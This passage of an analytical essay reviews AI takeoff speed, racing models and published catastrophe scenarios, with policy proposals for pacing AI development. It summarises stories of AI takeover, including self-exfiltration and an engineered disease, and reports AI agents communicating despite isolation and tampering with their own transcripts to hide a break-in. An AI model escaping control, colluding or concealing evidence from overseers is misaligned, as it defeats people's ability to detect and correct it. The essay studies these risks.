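All these comparisons could understate the real lead, because they leave out models that companies use but have not released. If a leader keeps each model to itself for three months and a follower releases its own at once, a public gap of three months means a real gap of six. The error disappears if both wait equally long, and Raschka's method also ignores any time an open model spent in private use. But leaders have a growing reason to wait, because a model is worth more inside the company the more it speeds up research. Public gaps may therefore become less informative about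 real gaps as the real gaps become more important.

A gap of the same number of months also matters more as progress speeds up. Epoch AI's figure of four months corresponded to eight ECI points, or two points a month. At that pace, a three-month lead equals six points, about the same as training with 2.5 times as much computing power. If the pace doubled across the industry, the same lead would equal 12 points, or more than six times the computing power.

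### Racing and safety

A small lead may affect how carefully the leader works. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has an ability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

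Suppose every team knows the others' abilities and thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The best team can then be sure of winning only if its safety level is no higher than its lead over the second team. With a lead of 0.3, it can choose a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.4, the second team could win by choosing just under 0.1, and would prefer that small chance of a good outcome to none.

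Less hostility between teams makes the race safer. If each team considers a rival's safe victory half as good as its own, the second team has less to gain from cutting corners, and a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.6.

More teams make the race more dangerous, because the best two are likely to be closer in ability. The table gives the average chance of disaster when teams are fully hostile and their abilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1. In the middle column, no team knows any team's ability, including its own.

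| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's ability | Everyone knows every team's ability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

Surprisingly, the risk is higher when teams know each other's abilities. A team that doesn't know where it stands only slightly improves its chance of winning by cutting safety a little. When everyone's abilities are known, a team with a narrow lead has to cut safety almost to nothing to stay ahead, and the harm from these close races outweighs the benefit of the occasional wide lead.

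The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model also leaves out the main way information could help, by letting teams check that their rivals are keeping an agreement to slow down. In a later paper on openness in AI development, Bostrom thinks openness about source code, science and possibly capability could tighten the competition around the time of advanced AI, but that openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly good.

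### What counts as one actor?

If AI systems do most of the work, the number of companies may be a poor measure of the number of actors. A company can run many copies of each model it trains, so most of the AI workers in a takeoff could be copies of a few models. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020) that advanced AI systems would probably be very similar, both for this reason and because followers tend to imitate whatever worked for the leader. He expected them to be similarly aligned too, so that either nearly all would do what people intended or nearly none would.

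Copies of one AI system share its flaws. Suppose each new AI design has a 10% chance of a serious hidden flaw. Among ten independently designed systems, there is a 65% chance that at least one is flawed, but only a one in ten billion chance that all of them are. With ten copies of one system, both chances are 10%. Copying makes it less likely that any system is flawed, but if one is, there are no sound systems to detect or stop it.

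Copies may also cooperate more easily, since they can have the same goals and predict each other's decisions. Keeping them apart can be hard. METR found in August 2026 that about 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated with each other, although they were supposed to be isolated. Their developer could not safely treat them as separate actors, though the finding doesn't show that they shared any lasting aim beyond their task.

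Different companies' systems might cooperate as well. In the comments on his 2021 review, Kokotajlo describes powerful AI systems forming a new coalition to overturn human control, much as factions do in a coup. In that case, a world with five equally matched companies would stay multipolar only until their AI systems reached an agreement. Conversely, copies of one model could become opponents if they worked for rival governments and received different instructions and further training.

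## Which kinds of takeoff lead to catastrophe?

Writers on AI risk worry about three kinds of catastrophe. AI systems could seize control from people, a small group of people could use AI to seize control from everyone else, or people could gradually lose influence without a takeover. The remedies partly conflict, because AI that reliably obeys its operators would prevent an AI takeover but would also appeal to a group planning a coup. And people could lose influence even if every AI system did what its owner wanted, because competing owners may hand over more and more decisions to AI to keep up.

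### The published failure stories

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training gives an AI goals nobody chose, and that an AI far more capable than people would pursue those goals at our expense. They illustrate a takeover with a story in which an AI called Sable copies itself out of the company that trained it, secretly gathers money and computing power, and releases an engineered disease that leaves the survivors dependent on AI.

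Christiano thinks failure will probably look different. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he describes two problems that could occur together. One, which he calls "going out with a whimper", is that AI makes it much easier to achieve goals that people can measure than goals they can't. For example, a police force can use trial and error to reduce reported crimes, but the easiest way may eventually be to hide crimes and suppress complaints. Companies, investors and legislators get what they measure too, while human judgement has less and less effect on where society is heading. People really do get richer for a while, so there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

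The other problem is AI that seeks influence. Such a system would do well in training, because that is how it gets deployed. If developers favour systems that seem helpful, they also favour influence-seekers that are good at seeming helpful. These systems behave well until the point where society couldn't recover if many of them failed at once. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack starts a chain of failures, and people are left with powerful systems they can't remove. This is Christiano's "bang", and it can follow years of gradual progress.

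In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or machine causing it. In his "production web", companies automate their management and then their engineering, because those that do get more done. They trade more with each other and less with anyone else. Eventually they use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Critch calls the competition behind this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning it would continue in much the same way if different companies played the same parts. The commenter tkgilbert adds that market structure, such as whether monopolies or unions exist, explains the result better than the choices of particular firms do.

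Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI can fill these roles, institutions lose much of their reason to look after human interests, and people lose the bargaining power to make them do so.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about people using AI to seize power. Coups have usually needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, any of whom might refuse. AI could do their work instead. Davidson and his co-authors worry most about AI workers loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties trained into widely used systems, and a small group with sole access to the most capable AI.

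| Story | Catastrophe | Fast or gradual takeoff? | Smooth or sudden? | Actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | AI takeover | Fast in the story, but the argument doesn't need it | Sudden, past a threshold | One AI |
| *What failure looks like*, "whimper" | Gradual loss of influence | Gradual | Smooth | Many |
| *What failure looks like*, "bang" | AI takeover | Gradual | Smooth progress, sudden loss of control | Many |
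| Critch, production web | Gradual loss of influence, then extinction | Gradual | Smooth | Many |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Gradual loss of influence | Gradual | Smooth | Many |
| Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar | Seizure of power by a small group | Either, but more dangerous if fast | Either | One group |

The "bang" needs a split entry because AI capability can grow at a steady rate and humans can still lose control of it suddenly.

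In *Distinguishing AI Takeover Scenarios* (2021), Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin sorted a similar set of stories by speed, number of actors and the goals of the AI systems. They found published stories for every combination of speed and number. A single AI takes over quickly in the classic "brain in a box" story, and many systems do in Critch's "flash economy". Kokotajlo's 2019 scenario is slow with one winner, and Christiano's stories are slow with many actors. Clarke and Martin treat a sudden jump as part of what makes a takeoff fast, so their comparison doesn't separate speed from continuity. It also doesn't show how likely any of the stories is, but it does show that people who worry about AI takeover have not found a combination of speed and number they consider safe.

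### What speed changes

A faster takeoff leaves less time to respond. Suppose a developer needs six months to correct a fault. If capability doubles every year, it grows 1.4-fold in that time. If it doubles every month, it grows 64-fold, and the developer has to apply the correction to a system that no longer resembles the one they studied.

| Time needed for a correction | Growth if capability doubles yearly | Growth if capability doubles monthly |
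|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.01-fold | 1.2-fold |
| One month | 1.06-fold | 2-fold |
| Six months | 1.4-fold | 64-fold |
| Two years | 4-fold | 17-million-fold |

Two years would be quick for major legislation, so in the right-hand column, new laws would have to be ready beforehand. A company that could fix faults within a week would cope much better.

AI could also speed up some responses. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Alan Chan and colleagues, notes that attack and defence might both move at machine speed in cybersecurity. Biology is less favourable to defence. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

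Gradual change is safer if people use the extra time to test each generation of AI, learn from accidents and pass laws. But they may also become dependent on AI during that time. In Christiano's "bang" scenario, a failure of many AI systems brings down the economy, which could happen only after years of deployment. If takeoff is fast enough, he expects the same basic problems to occur inside one AI laboratory, before the rest of the world relies on the technology.

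People could also respond well and still fail. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, Christiano imagines that society handles AI more competently than he expects, but that alignment is somewhat harder than he expects. The outcome is worse than his actual forecast.

### What jumps change

A jump in capability removes the chance to practise on slightly weaker systems. If models improve in small steps, developers can discover that one of them cheats on simple tasks before they build one that could cheat on important tasks. After a large jump, they may first discover the fault in a model where its consequences are most serious.

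This is a good argument for smooth progress as long as weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones. Yudkowsky describes a case where they don't, in which an AI behaves well until it can hide everything it does. Developers could practise for years on systems too weak to hide anything and learn the wrong lesson. Christiano also warns that if people deal well with small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade governments to pay for expensive precautions.

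A jump might get more attention than a series of small steps, and so provoke a stronger response. But that would help only if people could still stop the new system, so this is a weak reason to prefer jumps.

### What the number of actors changes

If only one project has the most capable AI, no rival can contain its mistakes, whether the mistake is a fault in the AI or trust in the wrong leader. With several comparable projects, one company's AI could help to detect and resist another's.

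More projects also make it harder to slow down. Suppose several companies agree to slow down, each has an independent 90% chance of keeping the agreement, and a single defection ends it. The agreement survives 81% of the time with two companies, 59% with five and 35% with ten. Inspections could raise those odds, but each company would have to trust them.

A single careful leader can spend its lead on testing and security without needing anyone else's agreement, as the best team can in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model. This is the strongest reason to prefer a takeoff with one actor, but it assumes that the leader is careful and stays careful as its power grows. Having one actor also reduces the risk of an AI takeover but increases the risk of a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend instead that several parties have access to the most dangerous capabilities, so that they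 can check each other.

The number of actors matters least for catastrophes in which humans gradually lose influence. In Critch's story, competition between companies drives this loss, but a single government that no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes could also come to neglect them.

### Can a model of growth predict the outcome?

Bostrom's equation gives the rate of improvement as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Neither term represents what the resulting system tries to achieve or whether people can correct it, so the equation alone can't determine whether a takeoff ends well. Yudkowsky uses "optimisation" more broadly, but even in his sense, the amount of optimisation doesn't determine which outcomes a process steers towards.

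The speed of a takeoff alone does not determine whether it leads to catastrophe. In one imagined takeoff, a company's AI goes from human level to superintelligence in three months. It does what people intend, outside inspectors can reliably confirm this, and courts can enforce limits on how the company uses it. Diseases disappear and people keep their say over the future. In another, the same change takes forty years. Every year AI does slightly more of the work of offices, armies and newspapers. Elections continue, but governments live off taxes on machines and have less and less reason to care who wins. By the time most people object, they no longer have the power to force a change.

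The fast takeoff ends well and the slow one ends badly, and both are consistent with the equation. The endings could be swapped without changing either growth curve, even if the equation predicted growth perfectly.

Growth still affects the odds. Suppose a fault appears in an AI system and people lose the ability to correct it after three more doublings of capability. Then

time available = 3 × doubling time

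and people avoid disaster only if they can detect and repair the fault within that time. The table assumes that any fault they fail to correct in time leads to catastrophe.

| Situation | Capability doubles yearly (36 months available) | Capability doubles monthly (3 months available) |
|---|---|---|
| No serious fault | Safe | Safe |
| People detect the fault in 1 month and repair it in 1 | Safe, with 34 months to spare | Safe, with 1 month to spare |
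| People detect the fault in 4 months and repair it in 6 | Safe, with 26 months to spare | Too late by 7 months |
| Nobody detects the fault | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |

Speed changes the outcome in only one of the four rows. It still matters, because that row may well describe reality. But someone who is confident that alignment is easy, or that a capable AI could hide its faults indefinitely, has little reason to care about takeoff speed. That may be why people at both extremes of the debate about AI risk sometimes consider it irrelevant.

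### The missing variables

The table contains three things that Bostrom's equation leaves out:

- alignment, or how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend
- detection, or how soon people notice when it doesn't
- response time, or how long they then take to correct it.

Correlated failure matters too, since copies of one AI can share a flaw and different systems can react to the same shock.

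Detection is already a practical problem. Chan and colleagues report that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee, and that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, also tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The incident still became public, so attempts to hide evidence can fail.

In Critch's account, competition between companies makes alignment and response time worse. The board of an automated company at first meets regularly with its AI chief executive to check that the AI is doing what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to stop holding them. Every board would prefer that all companies kept the meetings, but none wants to be the only one that does.

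Christiano objected that this doesn't explain why the companies' owners would lose out. An AI that really served them could compete just as hard, then spend the proceeds on what they wanted. It would also have good reason to warn them and to secure their food and water. Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that treating a number close to 1 as if it were 1 is dangerous, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is only about 4 in 10^44.

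The calculation is right, but it describes errors that compound without correction. If people restored full alignment after every thousand steps, it would never fall below about 90%. Critch's account is therefore most convincing as an explanation of why people might stop making corrections. It gives no estimate of how quickly that would happen or how likely people are to notice.

MTAIR's causal model covers more of the missing variables. In the model, people can avoid misaligned AI by solving alignment before advanced AI arrives or by correcting the systems afterwards. Correction depends on whether the systems accept it, whether they deceive people, and how fast their capabilities are growing. Takeoff speed therefore matters mainly when people rely on correction, as in the table above.

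The model then separates catastrophes in which one project or coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage from those in which nobody does. The second group includes both of Christiano's endings and a third, in which competition destroys most of what people value even though their AI systems are aligned. In the model, many systems can fail at once only if AI seeks influence and society depends on AI. The model covers coups as well as AI takeovers, because the leading project's AI may be obedient while the project's members have bad intentions.

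This list of causes is much better than the one Bostrom's equation provides, but it is not yet a forecast. MTAIR acknowledges that its treatment of outcomes is too binary. It leaves out worlds with a mixture of aligned and misaligned systems, and any chance of recovering from a temporary loss of control. The model also needs probabilities for steps that nobody has measured, such as how often training produces deceptive AI, so two people could accept the whole diagram and still disagree about whether catastrophe is likely.

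### Christiano's warning

Christiano has long been the leading advocate of the view that takeoff will be gradual. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel published on 16 November 2026, he warned of a severe risk of AI systems taking over within the next 6 to 12 months. He put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also gave about a one in three chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year at the current pace.

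These figures imply that he considers superintelligence very dangerous if it comes this soon. If the risk at full speed is well over 10%, and all of it comes from the one in three cases where superintelligence arrives, then more than 30% of those cases end in takeover. The figures are his personal judgements, and he didn't derive them from a model.

Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he was speaking as a private citizen. His view of fast takeoff has also not completely reversed, since he had already put its chance at 40 to 50% by his own definition. But superintelligence in 2027 would almost certainly arrive before world output had doubled over any four-year period, so there would not be the long economic warning he described in 2018.

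Paul Christiano's main short-term worry is that AI is automating its own development, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He sees very little chance that the transition will look smooth, and thinks people will probably need to slow it in some way. Weak security could make slowing down very damaging, because if a company built a dangerous system and held it back, someone could steal the system or the methods behind it and carry on. Christiano therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, which he thinks would take at least months, and possibly 6 to 12.

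The economist Ege Erdil expects more time. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion takes AI beyond every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both agreed that even a 20% chance is high enough to require a serious plan.

### Slowing takeoff on purpose

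Developers and governments partly choose the speed of takeoff, though forecasts often treat it as something to discover. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given capability level is developed in a country or worldwide.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of AI so that work on preventing its risks can keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. One commenter on the post asks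 whether Anthropic might have used that period for other stages of training anyway.

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model, a figure the project considers a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

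The estimate measures only how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, or to find faults sooner, the delay could reduce risk by more than two or three extra days would on their own. Nobody outside the company can yet tell how much it has achieved.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Such a wait lengthens the generation time of the feedback loop, so its effect recurs with every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much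 a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence.

| Result of the waiting period | 14-day wait | 60- to 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Lifland's figures assume that developers keep to the wait throughout the takeoff. The figure for the longer wait also assumes that it applies to every small improvement to an AI model. Even under these assumptions, researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing could add a year or two, but a 60-day wait would add about four months. All the estimates were calculated with the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

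How much delay is enough depends on how hard alignment is. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the right choices can make the risks very small. Amodei considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. By Amodei's account, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Lifland is right, the United States can't slow down for long enough by itself without losing its lead, so he wants it to pause AI research and try to negotiate an international agreement.

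Chan and colleagues made broader proposals in September 2026. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, notes that their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They want governments to consider:

- requiring companies to report how much of their AI research is automated, how they oversee it and what goes wrong
- placing independent auditors inside some companies
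- limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given period
- preparing ways to pause particular AI research projects in data centres
- developing tools to check whether companies and countries are keeping agreements to slow down.

Reporting and audits would mainly improve detection, and plans for a pause would shorten response time. Both could help even if the pace of AI progress stayed the same. Limits on capability growth would give people longer to act, but they would do little about a fault that nobody could detect.

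Chan and colleagues also accept that the dangers may be milder than they fear. AI could become superhuman in a few fields long before it becomes superhuman generally, or it could speed up safety research as much as everything else. Powers to slow AI could also be dangerous, because a government could use them to hold back every company except one it favoured. That would reduce the pressure to race, but it would give a small group sole access to advanced AI, making a coup easier.
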